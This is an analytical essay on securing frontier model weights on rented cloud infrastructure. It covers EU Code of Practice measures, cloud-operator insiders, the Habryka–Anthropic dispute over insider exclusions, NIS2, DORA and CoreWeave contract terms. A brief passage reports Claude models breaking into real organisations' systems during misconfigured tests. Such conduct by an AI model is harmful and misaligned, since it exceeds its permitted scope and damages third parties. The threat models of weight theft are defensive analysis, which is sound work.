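Inference exposes a fixed copy of the weights for longer than training does. Jain and colleagues point out that training changes the weights constantly, whereas a serving machine keeps the same copy in GPU memory for long periods. The weights can rarely be removed from memory between requests. Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLMs in Cloud* that the model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and reads the full set of weights from memory at each step.

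### The six protections for the weights

Appendix 4.2 of the Code of Practice lists six protections for "unreleased model parameters". The Code's security commitment lasts until the weights are publicly available for download, so "unreleased" most naturally means "not public", and the list covers models already on sale. The Code lists the same six protections whoever owns the machines.

The table applies them to a leased campus, a rented cluster and a managed model service. "Can do" covers work the provider can do itself, and "can ask" covers work only the other company can do. "Cannot see" marks what the provider has no technical means of observing. A contract could change some of these entries.

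| Protection | Leased campus | Rented cluster | Managed model service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of every device and location that stores weights | Can do: list its own servers and drives | Can do: record each machine it loads. Can ask: for serial numbers and the fate of replaced drives. Cannot see: backups below its own software | Can ask: for an inventory. Cannot see: whether the inventory is complete |
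| Access control, with alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device | Can do: both, on its servers and network | Can do: both, inside its own software. Can ask: for alerts from the operator's network. Cannot see: copying through lower layers | Can ask: for controls and alerts. Cannot see: the copying itself |
| Encryption in storage and in transit | Can do: encrypt and hold the keys | Can do: encrypt before upload and keep the keys elsewhere. Can ask: for encrypted links between machines | Can do: encrypt the delivery. Can ask: for encryption afterwards. Cannot see: every use of the operator's keys |
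| Decryption only for legitimate use, and only into temporary memory | Can do: configure its servers this way | Can do: stop its own software writing readable weights to a drive. Cannot see: memory copies that the hypervisor makes | Can ask: for the same rule. Cannot see: whether the operator follows it |
| Protection in use, through confidential computing "as appropriate" | Can do: buy suitable hardware and switch the protection on | Can ask: for suitable hardware. Can do: check the hardware's signed report before sending keys. Cannot see: some physical tampering | Can ask: for a service built this way, and for the right to check it. Cannot see: the running machine without that right |
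| Limits on physical access, with regular inspections | Can do: lock and inspect its own racks. Can ask: for limits on the landlord's staff and visitors | Can ask: for limits, visitor records and inspections. Cannot see: who is at the rack on a given day | Can ask: for the same. Cannot see: often, even which building holds a copy |

Encryption in storage is the protection that remains most effective on rented infrastructure, because the model provider can encrypt the weights before they leave its own systems. It protects them against discarded drives, misplaced backups and most curious storage administrators. It is less useful once the model is running, because a serving machine uses the weights legitimately all day, so a rule that permits decryption only for legitimate use permits it almost continuously.

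That makes the fifth protection, confidential computing, the most important for rented machines. It is hardware protection intended to keep even the machine's own administrators from reading data while it is being processed. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, ranks it fourth among the most important priorities for AI security. Yet it is one of the protections that the Code qualifies with "as appropriate". Jain and colleagues say that most inference runs without it and estimate that it increases delay by roughly 10 to 20 per cent.

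A provider can make its registry and copy alerts look complete when they cover only its own software. Even without an attack, the operator's storage system may make an automatic backup that the registry omits and that triggers no alert. A careful provider would ask about backups, snapshots and replaced parts before loading the weights, while it can still choose a different setup.

In the managed service, nearly every entry begins with a request to Amazon. The protection is not necessarily worse, since Amazon employs more security engineers than most of its customers, and one well-run system may be safer than a cluster that the provider configures in a hurry. But the provider learns about that protection almost entirely from Amazon, the company it is trying to assess. For better information, it would need contractual rights or hardware that it can check remotely.

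### When the provider cannot use a listed measure

For each protection, the Code states an objective and, separately, a means of achieving it. For example, the objective of the sixth protection is to prevent unauthorised physical access to systems that host the weights, and the listed means are to admit only staff who need to be there and to inspect the site regularly. Measure 6.2 lets a signatory use different means as long as they achieve the same objective.

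A model provider probably does not depart from a listed measure by having the cloud operator carry it out. The Code requires signatories to implement the measures, but it does not require their own employees to do the work. Oracle's guards, for example, can turn away a visitor as well as OpenAI's can. The provider does need good grounds to believe that the operator is doing the work. The provider departs from the measure if neither company carries it out, or if the provider cannot find out whether the operator does.

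Some substitutes for the Code's security measures are easy to defend. For example, the Code calls for signatories to store encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that holds keys so that ordinary software cannot easily copy them. On a rented virtual machine, the operator often provides a software imitation of this chip. A provider could instead keep its keys on a dedicated device in its own building and send one to the rented machine only when the model starts. For weights in storage, this is at least as good because the key is kept at a different site from the encrypted files.

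The registry is harder to keep, because a provider may be unable to learn which physical drives hold its files. It could encrypt every copy and record each key release, which would account for every copy that anyone can read. But the Code's objective is accountability over "all copies of stored model parameters", so the provider would have to argue that unreadable copies do not matter. That argument is reasonable while the keys are safe, but if they leak, the provider will need to find the copies it did not list.

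Physical access is harder still. Suppose an operator refuses inspections and the provider offers confidential computing as the alternative. This fails under a literal reading of the Code, because confidential computing does not keep an intruder away from the machine. However, the Code also requires its measures to be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to reduce systemic risk, and an intruder who can touch the server but obtain nothing poses much less of that risk. Whether the substitution is adequate therefore depends on how well the hardware resists an attacker with physical access.

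A weaker technical measure may be enough against a weaker attacker. Jain and colleagues developed software that scatters and shuffles the weights in GPU memory, so that the model is hard to reassemble from captured raw memory. It runs at close to normal speed and needs no special hardware. It is meant to make theft harder, but it does not protect against someone who controls the host operating system, the hypervisor or the firmware, all of which the operator controls on a rented virtual machine. The measure might help against a neighbouring tenant, but a provider whose Security Goal includes protection against a dishonest operator could not rely on it.

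The Security Goal determines whether a substitution is good enough. Measure 6.1 requires the goal to cover outside non-state attackers and insiders. Measure 6.2 requires whatever measures are appropriate to meet that goal, including those in the appendix, so completing all six rows of the table is a minimum.

Under Measure 7.3, the Model Report that a signatory submits to the AI Office for each model must describe the Security Goal and every security measure in place. It must also explain how the measures meet the goal and how far they follow standards or guidance such as RAND's report on securing model weights. If the provider has replaced a listed measure, it must justify how the alternative achieves the same objective. For a rented cluster, a convincing justification would identify the layer that the provider cannot control, the attacker who could use it and the measure that stops that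 attacker. A statement that the cloud operator is certified would not provide any of this information.

The words "as appropriate" may let a provider avoid justifying an alternative measure. It might decide that confidential computing is not appropriate for its cluster and conclude that it has not departed from any listed measure. But it would still have to explain how its other measures meet the Security Goal. If that goal includes protection against insiders with access to the running machine, the explanation should make the missing protection obvious. The AI Office would do well to read that explanation before the list of departures.

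Another gap is that the AI Office may not learn promptly when a model changes operator. The AI Office normally receives the first Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The provider must update the report when it has reason to believe that its case for acceptable risk has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include new capabilities, new uses and serious incidents, but not a move to another company's machines. A provider could therefore move a model from its own data centre to a rented one, decide that nothing material had changed, and send no update. For its most capable models, it usually has to send an update every six months, which limits the delay. The report must also state the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold, so a provider could close the gap by listing a change of operator among them.

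### Failures where two companies meet

In July 2025 NVIDIA fixed a serious flaw in its Container Toolkit, software that gives containers access to GPUs. A container packages a program with the files it needs and shares the host's operating system with other containers. Wiz, the security company that discovered the flaw, said it let a malicious container take full control of the host machine. Wiz called the risk systemic because many AI services at all the major cloud companies depend on the toolkit. SecurityWeek reported that the risk was greatest in managed services where customers run their own containers on shared GPUs.

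The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) told users to update the toolkit, and AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* gives the updated version as 1.17.8. On 18 July the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* entry, so the case is evidence of a weak boundary but not of a theft.

NVIDIA had to write the patch, but whoever ran the affected host had to install it. On a bare-metal cluster, that would often have been the model provider. In a managed service it was the cloud operator, and a model provider with weights on the service could neither install the patch nor see whether the operator had. The two can also share the task, as they do for images on Google Cloud's AI platform, where the operator publishes a corrected software image and the customer has to switch to it. Both companies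 can then believe the flaw is fixed while the old image is still running.

A failure in April 2026 involved a supplier's systems rather than a shared machine. Anthropic had given only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks. Bloomberg then reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) reports that one member was, or worked for, an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's online location using information from an earlier leak at another company.

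Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating possible access to its Mythos model through a "third-party vendor" environment. It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* linked the activity to an outside development platform, not the service Anthropic's ordinary customers use. In late April, the company had not confirmed how the group got in or whether it had cut off their access, VKTR reported.

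The demonstration makes it likely that the access was real, but the cause is less certain. None of these accounts describes a theft of weights, but the Code's security commitment also covers unauthorised access. The vendor was responsible for its own environment and staff, while Anthropic decided which vendors could reach the model and what proof of identity its systems required. If the reports are accurate, the restriction relied too much on outsiders not knowing where to look.

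Anthropic has published much more about a third case, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during four cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. The partner's environment was at fault, but Anthropic had run its models there without their usual cyber safeguards. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic called the incidents a failure of both operational security and the models' behaviour, and announced changes to its practices and plans for an independent review.

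This was a failure of isolation, which the protection of the weights also depends on, although the weights themselves were not attacked. The Code lists sandboxes, closed environments for running a model, as a defence against a model copying itself out. A sandbox built by another company can have an open connection that the provider doesn't know about. Anthropic discovered the fourth incident, from January 2026, only in August, after its first search had missed a set of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Testing the internet connection before each evaluation would have taken much less work than that search.

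The work of investigating such a failure can be as hard to divide as the work of preventing it. Google Cloud acknowledges that responsibilities for handling incidents "aren't easily defined" and that many incidents need the operator's help. Participants in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked ready-made response plans, adapted to AI supply chains, third among the most cost-effective security priorities. For a rented cluster, such a plan should specify who preserves the management controllers' logs and how quickly the provider receives them. The provider cannot collect those logs itself, and routine maintenance may erase them before the provider knows it needs them.

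## Whether the cloud operator's own staff count as a threat

In security, an insider is someone who can misuse access that an organisation has given them. When a model provider owns its machines, its insiders are mostly its own employees and contractors. If it rents them, people it did not hire also have access. A technician who replaces a failed chip at New Carlisle may work for Amazon or one of its suppliers, yet can touch a server that holds Claude's weights. An Amazon executive may never enter the building but can give orders to people who do.

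A cloud operator's technician is an insider if the term covers anyone with access, but an outsider who already has access if it covers only the model provider's own personnel. The provider did not hire the technician, cannot dismiss them and may not be able to name them. The definition matters because a provider may promise less protection against insiders than against outsiders.

If one of the operator's technicians steals the weights to sell them, the operator is a victim too, and its guards, logs and approval rules help protect the provider. The provider can't rely on those safeguards if the operator's management orders the theft, because the people who run them work for management.

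### What the Code requires

Measure 6.1 of the Code of Practice requires the Security Goal to cover non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the provider expects, taking into account the model's current and expected capabilities. The measure does not mention cloud operators' staff, but they are hard to exclude from these categories. If a provider does not consider a cloud technician who steals from it to be an insider, it has to treat the technician as an outside attacker, and the goal must cover those too.

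The Code gives providers more discretion over whether to treat the operator itself, acting as a company, as a threat. A provider might reasonably judge that Oracle's board will not order a theft, but it could hardly assume that no Oracle technician would steal. A good Security Goal for rented machines would therefore treat the two cases separately.

Appendix 4.4, which covers insiders, calls for measures including background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to the weights. This most naturally means the signatory's own employees and contractors. But Amazon works for Anthropic under contract, so "contractors" could include Amazon's staff, and the Code's rule that its measures should serve their purpose favours this wider reading. Even then, checks would be needed only for staff who might be able to read the weights, such as a technician who can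 attach equipment to a running server, and not for one who handles only encrypted drives.

Anthropic cannot easily vet Amazon's employees, so in practice Amazon would have to do it. Anthropic already delegates vetting elsewhere. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), vendors alone vetted roughly 50,000 people who gave feedback on Claude's answers. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key that let them use Claude Mythos Preview, apparently the incident that Bloomberg reported. They could use the model for about two weeks. Nobody obtained weights, so the case is only indirect evidence about data-centre staff, but it shows people who work for another company using limited access to gain more.

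Background checks also offer little protection against an operator's management, because an executive who orders a theft for commercial reasons may have a clean record.

### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made the risk from cloud operators' own staff a public issue in November 2025 with *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. The RSP is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It sets a security standard called ASL-3 for models that could, for example, significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Anthropic activated the standard in May 2025 when it launched Claude Opus 4.

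Habryka's argument has six steps:

1. Under ASL-3, Anthropic undertakes to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal its weights, including attempts by corporate espionage teams. That includes teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. The policy's exceptions do not apply. One covers sophisticated insiders, but "insiders" means people who work at Anthropic. Another covers about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build novel attacks on unknown software flaws, but this theft would not need such an attack.
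3. Claude's weights are in many ordinary data centres belonging to the three companies.
4. A senior executive at one of them could give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access to a machine with the weights, for instance by altering access logs or directing a new copy of the model to a different server.
5. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.
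6. Anthropic is therefore probably not meeting its commitment.

The conclusion follows if the first five steps hold, but Habryka had to infer several of them. He based the third on the many cloud regions where customers can use Claude. This is good evidence that the operators hold copies of Claude. It is weaker evidence of how many sites have them, because an operator can forward requests between regions, but the argument depends on only one copy being accessible. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic listed two models that require ASL-3 protection, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as available through all three companies' cloud services.

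For the fourth step, Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras in these buildings, or access logs that the operator could not falsify, but this is a guess about private contracts. For the fifth, he cited an Anthropic paper on protecting a model against people with physical access. Most of those protections were not standard practice in data centres, and he took the paper's framing as a sign that Anthropic's suppliers did not fully provide them.

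He objected to Anthropic's choice because he thought a policy should bind the company that wrote it, and that outsiders should know if it does not. He did not think the choice was especially reckless.

### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic extended its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed models, including clouds, and had made no exceptions for the companies Habryka named. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships.

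Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the three companies could extract the weights even with an executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered that a May 2025 amendment, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern. Clinton's two answers are consistent if Anthropic applies the same protections everywhere and those protections do not cover sophisticated insiders. On that reading, he rejected step 2. He gave no public evidence on steps 4 and 5.

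Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, also rejected step 2. He thought "insider" naturally covered people at other companies with authorised access, and cited the definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. He argued that people with authorised access are hard to defend against wherever they work, and that a company has its own reasons to vet them and keep their number small. He also doubted step 4, because he did not believe these companies had teams for stealing from partners or that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI was far more capable. He worried mainly about individual terrorists and small groups, given how capable the models were at the time.

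The wording of the 2025 policy mostly favours Habryka. Anthropic placed the exclusion in a footnote to the words "internal employees". A separate clause covers partners and requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the security criteria even in a third party's environment. But the footnote defines a sophisticated insider only by access, as an insider who has persistent access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access. If "insider" includes other companies' staff, that definition covers many people.

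Habryka estimated that the exclusion would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and the people he had asked had expected it to cover 50 to 100. The difference would matter even if nearly all of them were honest. If each person had a one in 10,000 chance of attempting a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt would be under 1 per cent with 75 people and about 26 per cent with 3,000.

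Karnofsky answered that he had meant people with authorised access to the weights. He did not think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had such access, and he did not know why the footnote referred to systems instead. This reading narrows the exclusion, but it also undermines much of the defence. A technician who can reach the server but has no permission to use the weights is no longer an excluded insider, so Anthropic has promised to withstand attacks by such a technician.

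Karnofsky accepted this. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against partners' employees who had physical access but no authorisation, though he did not know exactly how it had vetted its partners' controls. By then the disagreement had moved to step 5. Another participant argued that Amazon designs its servers so that even its most privileged staff cannot read customers' data. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. Neither man's reading of "insider" can settle the technical question of whether confidential computing can stop such attackers.

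Executives remained a difficult case. Habryka asked whether Anthropic could, without breaching its policy, send unencrypted weights to the heads of competing companies if they promised not to use them. Karnofsky pointed out that a theft by someone outside the policy's scope would still be a security incident. That is true, but Habryka's complaint was that such an incident would not break any commitment.

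A participant also objected that outside criminals commonly hack an insider and use that person's access. If Anthropic's defences do not cover sophisticated insiders, they may also fail against a criminal gang that has taken over an insider's account, even though criminal gangs are plainly in scope.

Habryka has the better case about what the policy means. Little public evidence supports either side on whether Amazon's or Google's staff could have taken the weights in 2025. Anthropic has a fair reason not to publish more, because a detailed account of its defences would also help an attacker.

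### How the policy changed

The disputed amendment came seven months after the list of attackers it modified. According to Anthropic's history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), before 14 May 2025 the company had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but for a provider that rents its machines, it is minor only if "insider" has the narrow meaning.

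Habryka suggested three remedies, in order of preference: an explicit exception for major cloud companies, a different word from "insider", or a clear definition. Karnofsky said he would argue for a clarification or revision in the next version. Anthropic then rewrote the whole policy as its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and moved much of the detail into regular risk reports.

| Document | Insiders and rival companies | Hosting partners |
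|---|---|---|
| Policy, May 2025 | Covers corporate espionage teams; excludes sophisticated insiders | Anthropic must document how models meet the same criteria on partners' systems |
| Risk report, February 2026 | Covers corporate espionage; excludes sophisticated insiders, with the same definition | Lists the Amazon, Google and Microsoft services that offer ASL-3 models |
| Policy, February 2026 | Recommends that the industry guard against even the most privileged insiders once AI can automate research | Rivals need not count as threats to each other's weights if a credible safety regime binds them |
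| Risk report, August 2026 | Covers corporate espionage; excludes sophisticated insiders | Names uneven security among computing providers as a growing problem |

Anthropic repeated the disputed definition almost word for word in its February 2026 risk report, three months after the argument about it, and still did not specify whether another company's technician is an "insider".

The same report lists ten notable security controls. For example, a second employee has to approve requests for access to the weights, only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems containing them, and privileged cloud accounts must re-authenticate every hour. These are sensible defences against a stolen password or a dishonest Anthropic employee, but they do much less against someone who controls the layers below Anthropic's software.

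Two of Anthropic's controls protect less well against the cloud operator's staff than against other attackers. The first limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments. At a limit of 10 megabits a second, for example, copying a two-terabyte model over the network would take more than 18 days, which leaves time to detect the theft. The limit does not slow down someone who copies the weights from the server's memory and carries them out on a drive. The second control uses the cloud platform's own policy tools to stop Anthropic's systems from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. Those tools work against Anthropic's staff and intruders, but they are weak protection against the operator, which runs them.

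The 2026 policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections and, once AI can automate research, to complete ambitious security projects and keep comprehensive logs of its internal AI development. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that it had begun two of these security projects by April. The stronger protection against insiders with maximal access is only an industry recommendation, and Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally in all circumstances. This protection would restrict "employees and contractors", up to and including the chief executive. That wording is close to Habryka's narrow meaning of "insider" and does not mention a cloud operator's staff.

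The recommendation about rivals applies to rented infrastructure because Google, Amazon and SpaceX all develop their own models. If a credible safety regime bound them and Anthropic, Anthropic would not have to treat them as threats to its weights. No such industry-wide regime exists yet, and it would have to cover theft, because a company can follow every rule about dangerous capabilities and still want a competitor's model.

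In August 2026 Anthropic still excluded sophisticated insiders and states that use novel attacks. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet defend against them. It also warned that its exposure grows as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security is unevenly developed, but did not name them. Habryka had made a similar point the previous November, when he suspected, with little confidence, that Microsoft's data centres were easier to break into than Amazon's or Google's.

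The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that ASL-3 was no longer enough. By then Anthropic had an internal model somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, and he thought its theft would be extremely bad. The objection has force because Karnofsky's defence of the exclusion depended on how capable the models were in 2025.

### Where this leaves the Security Goal

Anthropic's 2025 policy excludes insiders who have access to systems that process the weights. The Security Goal that Anthropic gives the AI Office may be stricter, because the company keeps regulatory requirements that go beyond its policy in separate documents. If the goal copied the exclusion, it would be hard to reconcile with the Code. It would leave out the insiders best placed to steal a model, whom Appendix 4.4 singles out for background checks.

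RAND's scale for the security of model weights has five levels, each defined by the attackers a developer could probably stop. The third covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and the fourth covers the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions. A cloud technician acting alone belongs at the third level. A large cloud company acting on its management's orders is closer to the fourth, since it has expert staff, knows the hardware and controls the building. A participant in the Habryka discussion found that RAND usually gives employees as its example of insiders, so it is unclear from the scale whether the cloud operator's employees count as insiders too.

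The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended RAND's second level for models that could significantly help with chemical or biological weapons, and the fourth for models that could fully automate AI research. The second level is below the one at which insiders become a main concern. This matters less for Google's own machines, because Google can vet and supervise the data-centre staff itself, than it would for a company that rents. OpenAI rents on a large scale, and its 2025 Preparedness Framework also tied security controls to a model's capability. Capability is a sensible basis for deciding how much protection a model needs, but a provider that rents also has to judge each operator.

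### What would deter an operator, and what would tempt it

Cloud companies have strong reasons not to steal a customer's model. Amazon and Google would each risk the $110 billion or more that Anthropic has committed to them, as well as their stakes in the company. Other customers would also have reason to leave. Max Hodak, an entrepreneur who argued with Habryka on Twitter, said the theft would almost certainly be a felony and could send executives to prison.

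Habryka agreed that a theft was unlikely. He guessed there was a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk in the following year. If that 6 per cent stayed constant, it would come to about 27 per cent over five years. These are one person's guesses, but a provider with a twenty-year lease should care more about the five-year figure than the one-year figure. Habryka cited Volkswagen as a precedent, because its staff cheated on emissions tests despite the severe consequences of being caught.

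He also sketched a case in which theft would pay. In it, 30 per cent of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing Claude raises Microsoft's chance of having it by 10 percentage points, and the chance of getting caught is 10 per cent. The expected gain is 3 per cent of the company's value, so the theft pays if discovery would cost Microsoft less than 30 per cent of its value. If the chance of getting caught were 50 per cent, that threshold would fall to 6 per cent. This calculation leaves out prison, which executives may fear more than a fall in the share price. But it shows how much deterrence depends on detection, and the operator of a rented machine controls much of the evidence.

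Detection also depends on what the thief does with the model. Selling access to a stolen copy of Claude would be reckless, because customers would probably recognise it. Studying its design in private, or using it to help train the company's own models, would be much harder to notice. A competitor can already learn a lot by paying to use Claude, which limits what it would gain by stealing the weights. Anthropic expects that gain to grow as it verifies customers more strictly and makes it harder to train rival models on Claude's answers.

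The company's fear of losing business does little to deter a single employee. A technician would not bear Amazon's $110 billion loss if Anthropic left, and a buyer might offer them many years' salary for one drive. But the operator has every reason to help catch an employee who steals alone, and its logs and approval rules are useful evidence. If management orders the theft, the provider has to rely on technology that blocks the operator's access, or on its choice of operator.

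A state could weaken these deterrents by ordering the operator to cooperate and shielding it from prosecution. It could also bribe or blackmail one technician without the operator's knowledge. In 2025 Anthropic excluded state programmes that specifically target it, including those that work by compromising an insider, from the scope of its ASL-3 standard.

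## Passing security requirements down by contract, and checking them

A model provider cannot supervise a cloud operator's technicians itself, but it can require the operator to do so by contract. EU law already makes many operators do some of what the provider would want, and the contract has to cover the rest.

### What EU law already requires of cloud operators

The main law is *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2. It applies to medium-sized and larger companies in certain sectors, including cloud computing and data centres, that provide services or carry out activities in the EU. They must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to secure the systems behind their services and those systems' physical surroundings.

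*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) gives the details for cloud and data-centre companies. They must control entry to the areas that house their systems and monitor their premises continuously for intruders. As far as feasible, they must check the backgrounds of people in sensitive roles. Where appropriate, they must log physical entry and all administrator activity. They also need rules for deleting data irretrievably. An operator that does all this well already provides much of what the Code of Practice expects at a site that holds model weights.

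NIS2 does not cover every company that hosts a model. It covers Amazon, Google and Microsoft because they sell cloud services in the EU, and an operator that offers services there without an EU office must appoint a representative in the EU. But TeraWulf, Anthropic's landlord in Kentucky, is presumably outside the directive unless it also does business in Europe. It is also unclear whether Amazon's duties extend to New Carlisle, an Indiana campus it runs for one American customer. The duty to secure systems has no exception for sites abroad, but the directive covers companies because of their activities in the EU. Under the directive's definition, a cloud computing service must offer an "elastic pool of shareable computing resources", which poorly describes a cluster that one company has reserved for years.

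Where NIS2 applies, it protects services, networks and data in general and has no specific rules for model weights. Operators must match their security to the risk, including the societal impact of an incident, so a company that hosts a dangerous model is arguably required to have stronger security than one that hosts online shops. But an operator that rents out bare machines may not know which models its customers store on them.

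The directive also requires operators to report significant incidents, but a model provider cannot rely on those reports to learn that its weights have been stolen. The operator has to warn a national authority, not the AI Office, within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72. Customers are entitled to notice only "where appropriate", and only of incidents likely to adversely affect the service. Copying the weights leaves the service running as before, so the operator could argue that it owes the model provider no notice.

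Even the national authority may not learn of an accidental leak. Under the European Commission's thresholds, a breach of a cloud service's data always counts as significant if it is suspected to be malicious. An accidental breach counts only if it affects more than 5 per cent of the service's EU users or more than a million of them, or if it meets a general test, such as costing a large operator more than €500,000. The theft of trade secrets also meets a general test, but only if the secrets belong to the operator.

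The part of NIS2 closest to what a model provider needs is its supply-chain duty, which requires operators to manage the security risks from their direct suppliers. *NIS2 Directive explained part 3 supply chain security* (DLA Piper, 2025) notes that the requirement is brief but could be among the most demanding, because companies may have to renegotiate contracts or replace suppliers. Under this duty, Amazon has to examine its landlord, but the directive does not oblige it to accept terms from Anthropic, its customer. Anthropic would have to manage the risks from Amazon only if NIS2 covered Anthropic too, which may depend on whether selling access to a model over the internet counts as a cloud computing service.

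### The clauses a provider needs

Flow-down means passing a security requirement to a supplier, and to that supplier's suppliers, by contract. The AI Act does not require it for systemic-risk models. Article 25(4), the Act's rule on written agreements with suppliers, concerns high-risk systems, so Oracle can lawfully host a systemic-risk model without promising anything about the model's weights. The Code of Practice does not list contract terms either, but a provider can derive them from the Code's measures.

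| Clause | Basis in the Code | What the operator would promise |
|---|---|---|
| List of sites | Registry of devices and locations (Appendix 4.2) | To name every building and machine that may hold weights, and to give notice before moving them |
| Staff screening | Background checks (Appendix 4.4) | To vet everyone who could reach readable weights, and to confirm this regularly |
| Access logs | Access management and limits on entry (Appendix 4.2) | To record entry to the server halls and use of the management controllers, and to share the records |
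| Subcontractors | No separate measure; follows from the limits on entry and the background checks | To obtain consent before using one, and to bind it to the same terms |
| Breach notice | Initial report within five days (Measure 9.3) | To alert the provider within a day, preserve evidence and supply the facts |
| Secure disposal | Protection until secure deletion (Commitment 6) | To wipe or destroy every drive, with a record for each serial number |
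| Audit and red-teaming | Site inspections (Appendix 4.2); outside reviews and simulated attacks (Appendix 4.5) | To admit the provider's inspectors and testers, sometimes without warning |
| Exit | Protection until secure deletion (Commitment 6) | To let the provider remove its weights, and to honour the other clauses until it has |

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives signatories five days to send the AI Office an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The five days begin when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. If Amazon discovered a theft and took 30 days to tell Anthropic, Anthropic could report on day 35 and still be on time, provided that Amazon's knowledge does not count as Anthropic's. A slow notice clause would therefore not necessarily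 make the provider miss its deadline, but it would give the thief an extra month, and a provider that had agreed to it would struggle to defend its protection as adequate.

The initial report must also cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the provider's response, to the best of the provider's knowledge. Much of this information would be in the operator's logs, so the clause needs one deadline for alerting the provider and another for handing over the information. If the operator hands over its logs within three days of the alert, the provider has two days left to write the report.

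### The model from finance

The most complete EU model for such a contract is *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554*, known as DORA, which governs how banks, insurers and other financial companies manage technology risks. Under Article 28, a bank that buys technology services remains fully responsible for meeting its own obligations, much as a model provider does under Article 55 of the AI Act. The bank must also have a plan for leaving suppliers that support its critical functions.

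Article 30 of DORA requires the contract to set out each side's rights and obligations clearly in one written document (Springlex, *Article 30 Key contractual provisions*, 2022). The contract must also specify whether the supplier may subcontract and where it stores and processes data (ITLawCo, *Article 30 of DORA ensuring compliance in ICT contracts*). For critical or important functions, it must give the bank unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit, and include exit provisions (Bastion, *DORA Contractual Requirements*). Supplementary rules extend the bank's policy on these contracts to subcontractors where a chain of suppliers supports such a function (reproduced in GraceGRC, *RTS third party ICT service policy*).

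A model provider could copy most of this list by replacing "critical or important function" with "any machine that may hold readable weights". The exit clause would need the most rewriting, because a bank wants its service to continue while it changes suppliers, but a model provider must also make sure that nothing is left on the old supplier's machines.

DORA also weakens an operator's claim that such terms are impractical, because the large cloud companies already sell to European banks. But banks have a bargaining advantage that OpenAI and Anthropic lack. A bank can tell Amazon that it cannot legally sign without an audit clause, and bank supervisors can inspect the most important suppliers, even abroad. The AI Act does not require any particular clause for a systemic-risk model, so the provider has to negotiate for each one.

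### What OpenAI and Meta obtained from CoreWeave

Contracts between model providers and cloud operators are usually secret, but CoreWeave, a specialist GPU cloud, has filed some with the US securities regulator. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which the two chief executives signed in May 2025, covers bare-metal machines. CoreWeave blacked out several deadlines and all the liability limits, and did not attach the exhibit that contains the security standards.

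OpenAI obtained a good deal:

- CoreWeave may not access, use or disclose the data on OpenAI's machines unless the law compels it to, and it has to notify OpenAI first.
- OpenAI may attack CoreWeave's systems to test them.
- CoreWeave needs OpenAI's approval before it subcontracts any material part of the service to an outside company, and is liable for subcontractors as if their actions were its own.
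- CoreWeave must report security incidents without undue delay and preserve the evidence. This includes unauthorised access to a subcontractor's facilities associated with OpenAI's confidential information.
- If CoreWeave ends the contract, it must remove OpenAI's technology and confidential information from the servers before it sells them or gives them to another customer.

The basic level of security is less impressive. CoreWeave must protect OpenAI at least as rigorously as it protects its own and others' data, and must keep up with industry standards such as SOC 2 and ISO. The contract treats anything stricter as a request for a new feature, which CoreWeave must provide unless technologically or commercially impracticable, with OpenAI paying the cost plus a margin. This is better than a right to refuse, but a provider's Security Goal should rise as its models become more capable, and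 each rise would require another negotiation over price and practicability.

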